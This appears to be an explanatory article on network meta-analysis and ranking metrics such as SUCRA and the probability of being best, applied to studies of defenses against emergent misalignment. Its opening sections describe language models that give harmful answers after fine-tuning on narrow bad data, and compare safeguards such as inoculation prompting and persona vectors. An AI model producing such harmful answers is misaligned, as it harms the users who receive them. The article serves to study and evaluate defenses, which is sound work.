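# Ranking AI safety methods from benchmark studies: what SUCRA and the probability of being best can and cannot show

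## What is a treatment hierarchy, and what would one for AI safety methods look like?

Network meta-analysis is a statistical technique for comparing three or more treatments when no single study has compared them all. Medical researchers use it to combine trials that share only some treatments. It often produces a treatment hierarchy, which ranks the treatments from best to worst by one number. That number may be the probability that a treatment is the best, or SUCRA (the surface under the cumulative ranking curve), which accounts for every rank a treatment might hold.

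AI safety research has the same kind of gap in its evidence. A safety method here means a technique developers apply to an AI model to make unsafe behaviour rarer, such as a change in training or a filter on the model's answers. Researchers usually test a new method against a few others on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule.

Take emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first described in 2025. Developers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, say insecure code, and the model then gives harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several safeguards against this, of which three matter here:

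- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to the model's prompt during training and removes it afterwards, so that the prompt rather than the model's character accounts for the bad behaviour.
- Persona vectors push the model's internal activations in an "evil" direction during training, so that the weights shift the other way to compensate.
- Interleaving++, the team's own method, mixes in harmless examples that deliberately misaligned models find much harder to predict than an aligned model does.

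A year later, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a fourth method, inoculation midtraining, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. This method teaches the model, before the fine-tuning, that unsafe behaviour belongs to a specially marked context. They compared it with inoculation prompting and with no safeguard, but not with persona vectors or Interleaving++. Neither paper therefore shows whether inoculation midtraining works better than Interleaving++.

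### Measuring one effect

Kaczér and colleagues asked every fine-tuned model 24 open-ended questions (eight questions, each in three formats). GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on bad medical advice without any safeguard, 19.75% of its answers were misaligned. With inoculation prompting, 9.75% were misaligned.

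Meta-analysts often express such a difference as a log odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the two percentages become odds of 0.246 and 0.108. Their ratio is 0.44, and its natural logarithm is −0.82. Zero would mean no difference, and a negative number means fewer misaligned answers. In *Network Meta-Analysis*, Davies and Galla (2022) explain the scale's practical advantages to physicists. Log odds can take any real value, and counting the good answers instead of the bad ones only flips the sign. However, a change in odds is easy to mistake for a change in percentage. The odds fell by 56% here, but the share of misaligned answers fell by 51%.

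Every such estimate has a standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of misaligned and other answers with the method, and *c* and *d* the same numbers without it, the usual approximation is

SE = √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*).

Kaczér and colleagues give percentages from single runs, without standard errors. If we assume for illustration that each percentage comes from 2,400 independent answers, the standard error for inoculation prompting is 0.09. For persona vectors, which left only 0.17% of answers misaligned, the log odds ratio is about −5.0 and its standard error is 0.50, because the estimate depends on only four misaligned answers. Very effective safety methods are therefore hard to measure precisely on this scale, and if a method left no misaligned answers, the formula would divide by zero.

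### Pooling several studies

A pairwise meta-analysis combines the results of several studies that compare the same two treatments. Most versions take a weighted average of those results, according to *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews. The most common version weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of the study's estimate, so more precise studies count for more.

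Kaczér and colleagues ran the same comparison after fine-tuning on each of four sets of bad examples, and these four comparisons can stand in for four studies. The standard errors below again assume that each percentage is based on 2,400 independent answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned, no safeguard | Misaligned, inoculation prompting | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
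| Code | 4.01% | 1.92% | −0.76 | 0.18 |
| Legal | 25.29% | 16.46% | −0.54 | 0.07 |
| Medical | 19.75% | 9.75% | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| Security | 26.25% | 17.88% | −0.49 | 0.07 |

The weighted average is −0.60, an odds ratio of 0.55 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.59. This fixed-effect analysis assumes that all four rows estimate one true effect and differ only by chance. Under that assumption, if every study were infinitely large, they would all give the same result (Hu, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020, *How to Conduct a Bayesian Network Meta-Analysis*).

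A random-effects analysis drops that assumption and lets the true effect differ from study to study. It estimates the average effect and the standard deviation of the true effects, τ (tau). The fixed-effect model is the special case where τ = 0. When τ is above 0, even infinitely large studies would disagree. For the four rows above, a standard estimator gives τ = 0.14. The average odds ratio barely changes, to 0.53, but its interval widens to 0.45–0.63.

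We need to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty here. Imprecision is uncertainty about the average effect due to limited data, and more data reduces it. Heterogeneity is real variation in the effect between studies. More data allows a better estimate of this variation but does not remove it.

Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues recommend expressing heterogeneity as a multiplier, exp(τ), in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (2026). With τ = 0.14, exp(τ) is 1.15, and about 95% of true odds ratios lie within a factor of 1.15² of the average, or roughly between 0.40 and 0.70, which is mild heterogeneity. Heterogeneity is much greater in their medical example, where thirteen trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis gave an average risk ratio of 0.49 and an exp(τ) of 1.75. If the vaccine halves the risk on average, the 95% range runs from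 0.16 to 1.53, or from excellent protection to some harm. They also stress that τ is poorly estimated from a handful of studies, and the estimate of 0.14 comes from only four rows of one paper.

### From pairs to a network

We can draw the emergent-misalignment evidence as a diagram with the base model in the middle, the four methods at the corners, and a line between any two that the same study has tested. Here, "base model" means the comparator, which is the same model with the same fine-tuning but without the safety method. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term often means a model before any instruction training.

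The experiments of Kaczér and colleagues connect the base model, inoculation prompting, persona vectors and Interleaving++ to one another with six lines. O'Brien and colleagues compare the base model, inoculation prompting and inoculation midtraining, which adds only two lines because the one between the base model and inoculation prompting is already drawn. Eight of the ten possible pairs are now connected. The two missing lines would connect inoculation midtraining to persona vectors and to Interleaving++.

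A line is direct evidence. Indirect evidence fills the gaps by subtraction. In the notation of Riley, Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments*, with effects on the log odds scale,

effect of A versus B = (effect of A versus C) − (effect of B versus C).

On questions outside the training domain, O'Brien and colleagues measured 17% misaligned behaviour with inoculation midtraining and 41% without it, a log odds ratio of −1.22. For Interleaving++, the simple average of the log odds ratios over the four fine-tuning sets is −3.13. The difference of 1.91 means the odds of a misaligned answer are about seven times as high with inoculation midtraining as with Interleaving++. The two methods can also be compared through inoculation prompting, which O'Brien and colleagues found about equal to inoculation midtraining outside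 the training domain. That comparison gives a factor of about twelve.

A network meta-analysis fits all the comparisons at once, usually with one τ for the whole network, and gives a single estimate for every pair. None of these figures is very reliable yet. The subtraction assumes transitivity, meaning that the two sets of studies are alike in everything that changes the size of the effects, but these two sets used very different models and tests. Indirect estimates also combine the errors of both comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances.

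Subtracting effects is still much better than comparing raw scores from different papers. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) rules out the medical equivalent, pooling single arms across trials, because it discards the comparison within each trial. In the AI example, the rates without a safeguard were 41% in one paper and between 4% and 26% in the other, so comparing raw rates would attribute differences between the models and tests to the methods. Raw scores can also depend on the judge. When Kaczér and colleagues re-scored a subset of their answers with GPT-4o, the order of the methods held but the absolute scores could shift.

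Medical networks can be far larger. Riley and colleagues analysed 28 trials of eight clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack, which directly compared only 13 of the 28 possible pairs. In such a network, indirect evidence can far outweigh direct evidence. For one pair, the two trials that compared them directly gave an odds ratio of 3.87, while the whole network gave 1.19, with nearly 98% of the weight coming from trials of other pairs. Those other trials make the estimate much more precise, provided they are relevant to the comparison. For this pair, a check found that the direct and indirect evidence disagreed.

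### Where the analogy with trials is loose

| In medicine | In AI safety |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Safety method |
| Placebo or common comparator | Base model |
| Trial | Benchmark study: one experiment that scores methods, or a method and its base model, on one benchmark |
| Patient | One answer to one test question |
| Adverse event | Unsafe answer |

The row for patients is the weakest match. A trial randomises patients so that the groups are alike on average. A benchmark study doesn't need to randomise, because every version of the model can answer the same questions, and in that respect it is a cleaner experiment. But it is less clear what counts as the sample. Answers to the same question resemble each other, so 2,400 answers to 24 questions give less information than results from 2,400 patients, and the standard errors above are probably too small.

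Training also introduces random variation. In one set of reinforcement-learning experiments (training by reward), O'Brien and colleagues found that inoculation prompting prevented misalignment in some runs but failed in at least one other, even though only the random seed differed. Researchers cannot detect this variation from a single run, however many answers they collect from it.

Each new clinical trial recruits new patients, but both AI papers reuse the eight questions that Betley and colleagues wrote, though O'Brien and colleagues add five other tests. Ten more studies with those eight questions would teach us a lot about how the methods perform on them, but little about how they perform on anything else a user might ask. A standard meta-analysis would still treat the ten studies as new evidence and report a narrower interval.

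AI researchers who propose a method usually also choose the settings for the methods they compare it with. In a drug trial, regulators would object if a company adjusted the dose of a rival's drug to suit itself. Kaczér and colleagues tuned every method before their main comparison, reported that results depend strongly on these settings, and judged their own method the best overall. This is no sign of bad faith, but readers should expect such comparisons to favour the researchers' own method. The result of O'Brien and colleagues is more persuasive in this respect, because their own method failed to beat inoculation prompting.

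The two teams tested different versions of inoculation prompting. Kaczér and colleagues used one general sentence telling the model that it was evil and malicious. O'Brien and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of an instruction to give dangerous advice, which closely matched their training data. A reviewer has to decide whether these are one treatment or two, and the decision changes the network. Medical reviewers face the same decision with, for example, different doses of a drug.

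The comparator varies as well. Sugar pills are much the same in every trial, but Qwen2.5-7B differs from the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that O'Brien and colleagues used, and a method's effect can depend on the model. Inoculation prompting worked better in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen than in the 7-billion one. Inoculation midtraining, with settings tuned at 120 billion parameters, was ineffective at 30 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues also ran two versions of "no safeguard". The 41% above comes from the version that kept the special system prompts and left out only the midtraining, which is the closer match to a placebo.

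### Ranking methods is not ranking models

Most public AI rankings compare models. A model's safety score reflects everything its developer did, from the choice of training data to the last filter, and may help a customer choose between products. A ranking of methods should help a developer decide what to do to a given model, so it has to be based on comparisons of the same model with and without each method.

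A ranking of models can easily disagree with a ranking of safety methods. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the unprotected Qwen model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, while Nemotron with inoculation midtraining gave them 17% of the time on its own tests. Inoculation midtraining more than halved Nemotron's rate, so Qwen's higher place in a table of models would not mean that the method does harm. Researchers have already ranked AI models by SUCRA, but nobody seems to have published a network meta-analysis of safety methods.

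### Where hierarchies came from, and why readers want them

The standard reference for SUCRA is a 2011 tutorial by Salanti, Ades and Ioannidis, *Graphical methods and numerical summaries for presenting results from multiple-treatment meta-analysis*, but the wish to identify a best treatment is older. In a 2008 workshop for reviewers, *Multiple-treatments meta-analysis*, Salanti, Jueni and Caldwell presented the ranking of treatments as an advantage of the method over head-to-head meta-analysis.

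The demand for treatment hierarchies comes partly from the kind of studies that people fund. Hu and colleagues describe this problem with antibiotics for respiratory disease in cattle. Manufacturers mostly test them against placebo because licensing requires it, but vets want to know which antibiotic works best. AI developers are in much the same position as the vets when studies compare each new method only with its base model and one or two rivals.

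The other reason is the large number of results. A network of *n* treatments has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six treatments produce 15 estimates, each with its own interval. This may explain why 43% of published network meta-analyses report at least one ranking metric, as Evrenoglou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria*.

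Mbuagbaw, Rochwerg and colleagues, in *Approaches to interpreting and choosing the best treatments in network meta-analyses*, give the example of six fluids that doctors infuse in patients with sepsis. SUCRA ranked them from balanced crystalloid at 84% down to light starch at 24%. Only one of the 15 pairwise comparisons, between the top and bottom fluids, showed a convincing difference in mortality. The journal's reviewers thought the risk of misreading was so great that they insisted on removing the rankings from the published paper.

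Few methodologists would go that far in general. Chaimani and colleagues advise reviewers to treat ranking as a secondary aim that supplements the estimated effects. Chiocchia, White and Salanti (2022), in *The complexity underlying treatment rankings*, want reviewers to state in advance which question their hierarchy should answer, because ranking metrics define the preferable treatment differently and can put the same treatments in a different order.

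## What do the probability of being best, SUCRA and the P-score calculate?

If we knew the true average effect of every safety method, we could sort the methods by effect. A network meta-analysis gives only estimates with standard errors, so the same data usually fit several orders of the methods. Each ranking metric summarises these possible orders differently.

### Simulating the possible orders

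Take four safety methods, A, B, C and D, and suppose that a network meta-analysis has estimated how each one changes the log odds of an unsafe answer. Papakonstantinou, Salanti and colleagues (2022), in *Answering complex hierarchy questions in network meta-analysis*, describe how to get from such estimates to ranks:

1. Draw one random set of true average effects from the distribution that the analysis supports.
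2. Rank the methods in that draw.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often each method takes each rank.

Bayesian analysts draw from the posterior distribution, which describes how probable each set of true effects is, given the data and their prior assumptions. Frequentist analysts treat the true effects as fixed but unknown, and draw from a normal distribution centred on the estimated effects. Both draw all the effects together, because the estimates share some errors. For example, if the base model did unusually badly in one study by chance, every method in that study will look too good.

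Within a single draw there is no uncertainty left, so ranking is easy. With *T* methods,

rank of method *i* = *T* − (number of methods that *i* beats),

which is the formula in *Identifying compromise solutions across multiple treatment benefit-harm profiles in multivariate network meta-analysis* (2026). To "beat" another method means to have the better average effect in that draw. A method that beats all three of the others has rank 4 − 3 = 1.

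Real analyses use thousands of draws, but twenty are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose they came out like this:

| Order, best to worst | Draws |
|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 5 |
| A, B, D, C | 3 |
| B, A, D, C | 3 |
| C, B, A, D | 2 |
| C, A, D, B | 1 |
| C, B, D, A | 1 |
| A, C, B, D | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 1 |
| A, D, B, C | 1 |
| B, D, A, C | 1 |

The rank probability *p*(*i*, *r*) is the share of draws in which method *i* has rank *r*. Method A comes first in six of the twenty draws, so *p*(A, 1) is 30%.

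| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 25% | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| C | 45% | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| D | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Each row adds up to 100% because every method must have some rank, and each column does because some method must hold each rank. A chart of one row is called a rankogram. A's rankogram has a single peak at second place, while C's has two, at first and last.

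The first column gives each method's probability of being best, which is highest for C, at 45%. This is the probability that C has the best true average effect, not the share of questions to which C gives the safest answer. It also isn't the probability that C is the best choice, a misreading that Salanti, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the treatment hierarchy question in network meta-analysis*, found in many published reports. The best choice also depends on things like cost and side effects, which the analysis may not cover, so Papakonstantinou and colleagues prefer the name "probability of producing the best value".

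Increasing the number of draws makes the calculation more precise but adds no information about the four methods. With 10,000 draws, a probability of 45% has a simulation error of about half a percentage point. With a million draws, the error would be negligible.

### From rank probabilities to SUCRA

The probability of being best uses only the first column. SUCRA uses the whole table. To calculate it, first add up each row from the left to get the cumulative probabilities:

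*F*(*i*, *r*) = *p*(*i*, 1) + *p*(*i*, 2) + … + *p*(*i*, *r*).

This is the probability that method *i* is among the top *r*. For A, the values are 30% for first place, 80% for the top two and 95% for the top three. The value for the top four is always 100%, so the formula leaves it out and averages the rest:

SUCRA(*i*) = [*F*(*i*, 1) + *F*(*i*, 2) + … + *F*(*i*, *T* − 1)] / (*T* − 1).

A's SUCRA is therefore (0.30 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3, or 68%. The same calculation gives 60% for B, 52% for C and 20% for D. The name comes from the graph of cumulative probability against rank, where SUCRA is the area under the curve as a share of the largest possible area.

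C has the highest probability of being best but only the third-highest SUCRA. Its curve starts highest, at 45%, but then hardly rises because C also has a 40% chance of being last. In a real network, a split like this usually means the data on C are sparse.

The mean rank contains the same information as SUCRA on a different scale:

mean rank = *T* − (*T* − 1) × SUCRA.

For A this gives 4 − 3 × 0.683 = 1.95. The others have mean ranks of 2.20, 2.45 and 3.40. A method certain to be first has a SUCRA of 100% and a mean rank of 1, and one certain to be last has a SUCRA of 0% and a mean rank of *T*. SUCRA and mean rank always rank the methods in the same order.

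The median rank is the middle value when we sort a method's ranks from all the draws. It's easy to read because it's usually a whole number, but Salanti and colleagues point out that ties can hide small differences. A and B both have a median rank of 2, although A is ahead on every other metric. C's median falls between 2 and 3.

C comes second or third in only 15% of the draws, although its median and its SUCRA of 52% both suggest a middling method. The SUCRA alone doesn't distinguish a method that is reliably average from one that may be either the best or the worst, so the rankogram is worth printing beside it.

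### The P-score

There is another way to get the same SUCRA values, which needs no ranks at all. Count how often each method beats each of the others in the twenty draws, and take the average of each row:

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 55% | 90% | 68% |
| B | 40% | – | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| C | 45% | 50% | – | 60% | 52% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 40% | – | 20% |

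A method's rank is one plus the number of methods that beat it, so its mean rank depends only on how often it loses to each competitor. SUCRA is therefore the expected share of competitors that the method beats.

Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, used this to avoid simulation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the entries in such a table come straight from the estimates. Write *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ for the estimated effects of two methods, scaled so that higher is better, and *s*ᵢⱼ for the standard error of their difference. Then

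*P*ᵢⱼ = Φ((*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ) / *s*ᵢⱼ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A's estimate is 0.3 better than B's and the standard error of the difference is also 0.3, the ratio is 1 and Φ(1) is 0.84. Two equal estimates give 0.5, whatever the standard error. The P-score of method *i* is the average of *P*ᵢⱼ over its *T* − 1 competitors.

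The P-score's name refers to p-values. In the example, 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 is the one-sided p-value, the probability of seeing a lead at least this large for A if the two methods were equally good. Frequentists regard the true effects as fixed, so strictly speaking they don't talk about "the probability that A is better than B". Rücker and Schwarzer therefore describe the P-score as an average "extent of certainty".

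Rücker and Schwarzer tested the P-score on 26 studies of ten diabetes treatments, including placebo, with a measure of blood sugar as the outcome. Metformin's nine pairwise values ranged from 0.26 against rosiglitazone to 1.00 against placebo. Its P-score was 0.782, and its SUCRA from a Bayesian simulation was 0.780. The two scores differed by at most 0.01 for all ten treatments. In a second dataset, on depression, two drug classes with nearly equal scores changed places between the Bayesian and the frequentist analysis. Rücker and Schwarzer attributed this to small differences in the estimated effects rather than to the choice of metric.

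The diabetes data also contain a real but milder case of the disagreement over method C. Pioglitazone had a 23% probability of being best and metformin 15%, but metformin, whose effect was estimated more precisely, was slightly ahead on SUCRA, at 0.780 against 0.773. Neither order means much, because the estimated effects were almost identical and each drug had a 50% probability of beating the other.

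The P-score doesn't calculate rank probabilities, so it can't produce a rankogram or show that a method has a 40% chance of being last. It also assumes a normal distribution, which is doubtful when unsafe answers are very rare, as they were with persona vectors. The uncertainty around the estimate is then lopsided, and simulation from a Bayesian posterior can allow for this.

Rücker and Schwarzer don't think SUCRA or the P-score adds much, because both mostly follow the order of the estimated effects. They recommend that reviewers always show the effects with their intervals.

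### Every score depends on the competitors

The average SUCRA of the methods in a ranking is always 50%. In each draw, every pair of methods produces one win and one loss, so methods beat half of their competitors on average. The same holds for P-scores, because *P*ᵢⱼ and *P*ⱼᵢ add up to 1.

SUCRA therefore doesn't measure absolute safety. Suppose four methods leave 40%, 41%, 42% and 43% of answers unsafe, and the studies are large enough to make their order certain. Their SUCRA values are then 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. Four methods that leave 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% of answers unsafe would get the same values if their order were also certain. A method can have a SUCRA of 90% and still be too unsafe for any developer to rely on, if the others are worse.

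Adding a weak competitor raises everyone else's score. Suppose we add a method E that comes last in every draw:

| Method | SUCRA among A–D | SUCRA with E added | SUCRA with D left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 76% | 57.5% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 45% |
| C | 52% | 64% | 47.5% |
| D | 20% | 40% | – |
| E | – | 0% | – |

D's score doubles even though we have learned nothing new about D. Salanti and colleagues give a similar example with three drugs that have the same estimated effect. Ranked on their own, all three would have a SUCRA of 50%. Adding a clearly inferior placebo raises their scores to between 65% and 67%. The scores in a league table of safety methods therefore depend on whether it includes the base model, which most methods should beat.

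More worrying, B and C change places in the last column of the table, which uses the same twenty draws but leaves D out of the ranking. B and C beat each other equally often, so B had led only because it beat D more often than C did. A developer choosing between B and C has no obvious reason to care how often each beats D. The probability of being best doesn't change here because D never came first, but it would change if we removed a method that sometimes came first.

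Ranking by SUCRA is the same as a Borda count if we treat each draw as a ballot that lists the methods in order. In a Borda count, candidates score points for their place on each ballot, and voting theorists know that adding or removing a losing candidate can change who wins.

AI leaderboards have the same weakness when they rank models by mean win rate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines a model's win rate on a dataset as the share of models that it matches or outscores, and averages this over all datasets. The formula closely resembles SUCRA, but SUCRA averages over uncertainty about the true effects, while mean win rate treats every score as exact and so makes no allowance for chance.

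Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Arrow* that adding one model to such a ranking can change the order of the others. They took the 15 most accurate language models on a set of world history questions and ranked them by their average place on accuracy, speed and answer length. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, dropping below GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined. The arithmetic would be the same for safety methods.

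The scores are relative, but *Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Treatment Ranking in Network Meta-Analysis* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake SUCRA for an absolute measure. The paper adds that it is unclear whether a SUCRA of 0.80 is substantially better than one of 0.75. We also cannot compare scores from separate rankings. A clinical review, *Comparative effectiveness of statins, metformin, and vitamin D, for prevention of preeclampsia*, states that its SUCRA values are valid only within one connected network and for one outcome. A method that scores 85% in one network may be worse than a method that scores 60% against stronger competitors in another.

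### Which question does the ranking answer?

Salanti and colleagues think ranking metrics produce conflicting orders because each metric is used to answer a different "treatment hierarchy question". They therefore reject the common criticism that these conflicts make the metrics unreliable.

With three or more treatments, one can have the best estimate, another the highest probability of being best, and a third the highest SUCRA. With only two, SUCRA equals the probability of being best, and the treatment with the better estimate also has the higher probability as long as the uncertainty is symmetric.

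| Metric | Question | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated average effect | Which method has the best estimated effect? | How uncertain the estimates are |
| Probability of being best | Which method is most likely to have the best true average effect? | Every rank below first, including the chance of being last |
| SUCRA, P-score or mean rank | Which method can be expected to beat the largest share of its competitors? | Whether a middling score means a reliably average method or an uncertain one, and how much better the winners are |
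| Median rank | Which method has the best middle rank? | How bad the worst plausible ranks are, and differences too small to break a tie |

A ranking can also answer other questions. Salanti and colleagues imagine three drugs that lower cholesterol. Drug B gives the lowest estimated average level, but drug C, which researchers have studied more, is the most likely to bring the average below a target of 2.5 mmol/L. A doctor who cares only about the target would therefore prefer C, even though B is the better choice for getting the lowest expected level.

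A developer might similarly ask which method is most likely to keep unsafe answers below 1%. Relative effects alone can't answer this, because the result also depends on the base model's rate of unsafe answers. The pooled odds ratio of 0.55 for inoculation prompting in the previous section would reduce a rate of 4% to about 2.2%, and a rate of 26% to about 16%. Unlike SUCRA, a ranking based on a safety threshold therefore needs an assumption about the base model's rate.

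A complete question also has to specify the outcome, how to measure it and which population the ranking is for. *Personalized treatment hierarchies in Bayesian network meta-analysis* (Wigle and Moodie, 2026) shows that when a model lets treatment effects depend on patients' characteristics, reviewers should rank the treatments for a particular kind of patient. For safety methods, the corresponding characteristic could be the size of the AI model.

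*Agreement between ranking metrics in network meta-analysis* covers 232 published networks. Reviewers reported the probability of being best for 35.8% of them and SUCRA for only 6.9%. According to Salanti and colleagues, reviewers did not define what they meant by the preferable treatment in any of the 232.

Researchers disagree about whether all the metrics are equally legitimate. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against ranking by the probability of being best alone, because it can rank treatments with little evidence too high. Salanti and colleagues reply that there is no "gold standard" hierarchy against which to judge such a ranking wrong. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to know the result. Chiocchia and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the hierarchy-question paper, doubt that the probability of being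 best addresses the question that matters to patients.

Daly, Tan and Béliveau (2025) also object to SUCRA in *Uncovering All Highly Credible Binary Treatment Hierarchy Questions in Network Meta-Analysis*. They argue that SUCRA, mean rank and median rank describe the current data, and that "Which method has the highest SUCRA?" is not a question about the true order. They prefer to calculate the probability that a statement such as "A is among the top two" is true. In our example, that probability is 80%, and the probability that "A and B are the top two" is 40%.

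This seems right as a point about interpretation. With unlimited data, we would know whether A is in the top two, and its SUCRA would no longer be 68%. It would be 100%, 67%, 33% or 0%, depending on A's true rank. A SUCRA between those values partly reflects how much we don't know.

Calculating the probability that several methods hold particular ranks at once requires the original draws, not just a table of rank probabilities. A is first and B is second in 20% of our draws, but multiplying the separate probabilities (30% for A being first and 35% for B being second) gives only 10.5%. The two figures differ because the ranks depend on one another, since two methods can't hold the same place. Readers therefore can't work out such probabilities from published analyses that report only SUCRA values or rankograms.

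Liang Zhen, Béliveau and Schonlau (2026), in *Visualizing Joint Ranking Distributions in Network Meta-Analysis with Hammock Plots*, used 19,998 draws to rank the eight clot-dissolving treatments from the 28 heart-attack trials described earlier. Urokinase was the most likely to be best, while accelerated alteplase had the highest SUCRA. Four ranking metrics gave four different orders, but no treatment moved by more than two places between them, which might suggest that the ranking was fairly stable.

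The eight treatments can be ranked in 40,320 orders, and the most probable one had a probability of 1.28%. None of the four metrics produced any of the three most probable orders. But the same four drugs filled the top four places, in any order, in 45.3% of the draws. The probability that at least one of the other four drugs belonged in the top four was therefore 54.7%.

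## Why can a poorly tested method come out first?

In the previous section's twenty draws, method C had the highest probability of being best but also a 40% chance of being last. Sparse data often produce this pattern. If researchers have barely tested a method, its true effect could be much better or much worse than estimated, and the probability of being best counts only the chance that it is much better.

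### Wide distributions reach both extremes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues give an example of three treatments whose estimated effects are the same and differ only in precision. Treatment 3 has the least precise estimate.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Treatment 2 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Treatment 3 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 50% |

Each treatment has a 50% chance of beating either of the others, so all three have the same SUCRA. But treatment 3 has by far the highest probability of being best. Its distribution is wide, so its true effect probably falls outside the narrow gap between the other two, where it is equally likely to be better than both or worse than both.

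A poorly tested method's advantage grows with the number of competitors. For example, ten safety methods might have the same estimated effect on the log odds scale, nine with a standard error of 0.1 and a new one with a standard error of 0.5. If the errors are normal and independent, the new method has a 38% probability of being best and the same probability of being worst. Each of the other nine has just under a 7% probability of being best. If researchers kept testing the nine but not the new one, the new method's probability of being best would rise towards 50%.

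Ranking by estimated effect has the same problem. Suppose all ten methods are equally good and their estimates have the same standard errors as before. The new method's estimate varies five times as widely as the others, so it has a 38% chance of ranking first, compared with 10% if all the standard errors were equal. The only advantage of a list of estimates is that researchers usually report an interval with each one, which shows how uncertain the leader's estimate is.

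### SUCRA can move in either direction

Salanti and colleagues compare the metrics in a similar example, which adds a clearly inferior placebo. Drugs A, B and C have equal estimates, with A's the most precise and C's the least:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being best | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| SUCRA | 67% | 66% | 65% |

The two orders are opposite, although the SUCRA values are too close for the differences to mean much. C's value is slightly lower because C has a 6% chance of finishing last, behind even the placebo, compared with 0.1% for A.

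SUCRA therefore seems much less sensitive to unequal precision, but it isn't immune. In another example from the same paper, lower values are better, and the estimates are 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 10 for placebo. All four distributions start with a standard deviation of 3. Salanti and colleagues then widen only A's:

| Standard deviation of A | SUCRA of A | B | C | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
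| 3 | 75% | 66% | 56% | 3% |
| 10 | 64% | 68% | 60% | 9% |
| 15 | 60% | 68% | 60% | 12% |
| 20 | 58% | 68% | 61% | 14% |

A still has the best estimate in every row, but it drops from first place to third.

This happens because SUCRA averages pairwise probabilities, which move towards 50% as the standard errors grow. A's chance of beating placebo falls from 98% to 67%, and its chance of beating B falls from 59% to 52%. Imprecision therefore pulls a method's SUCRA towards 50%, which lowers it for a method with a good estimate and raises it for one with a poor estimate. Placebo's SUCRA also rises, from 3% to 14%.

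A's probability of being best hardly changes in this example, going from 48% at the start to about 49% when the standard deviation is 20. At that point, A ranks first on the probability of being best and third on SUCRA.

Salanti and colleagues also consider a treatment C, which has the worst of four estimates, again starting with equal standard deviations. Doubling C's standard deviation is enough to rank it above treatment A on the probability of being best. On SUCRA, C ranks above A only when its standard deviation is 7.5 times A's.

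### Two medical rankings

Chiocchia and colleagues describe a real network of nine treatments for high blood pressure in people without cardiovascular disease, with death from any cause as the outcome. One of the treatments, "conventional therapy", was ill-defined and appeared in only one trial. It ranked first on the probability of being best, third or fourth on the estimated effect and sixth on SUCRA.

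The nine estimates were all quite similar, and only the one for conventional therapy had a very wide interval. A doctor who followed the probability of being best would have chosen conventional therapy, which had the least evidence and was only vaguely defined. A ranking of safety methods could easily include an equally vague entry, such as "standard safety training".

A more recent case is *Exercise Interventions for PTSD* (Eun and Yoo, 2026), whose main network contained eleven trials with a total of 754 participants with post-traumatic stress disorder or serious symptoms of it. The trials compared yoga, resistance exercise and mixed exercise programmes with active controls, such as structured education, or inactive ones, such as a waiting list. No trial compared two kinds of exercise with each other.

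| | Yoga | Resistance exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 6 | 1 |
| Effect against active control | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.73 to 0.08 | −1.32 to 0.68 |
| Probability of being best | 40.4% | 47.9% |
| SUCRA | 81% | 69% |

The effects are in standard deviations of the symptom score, and negative numbers mean fewer symptoms. The two estimates agree to two decimal places, but the interval for resistance exercise is about two and a half times as wide as the one for yoga. Resistance exercise ranks first on the probability of being best, while yoga ranks first on SUCRA. Both intervals include zero, so either exercise might have no effect.

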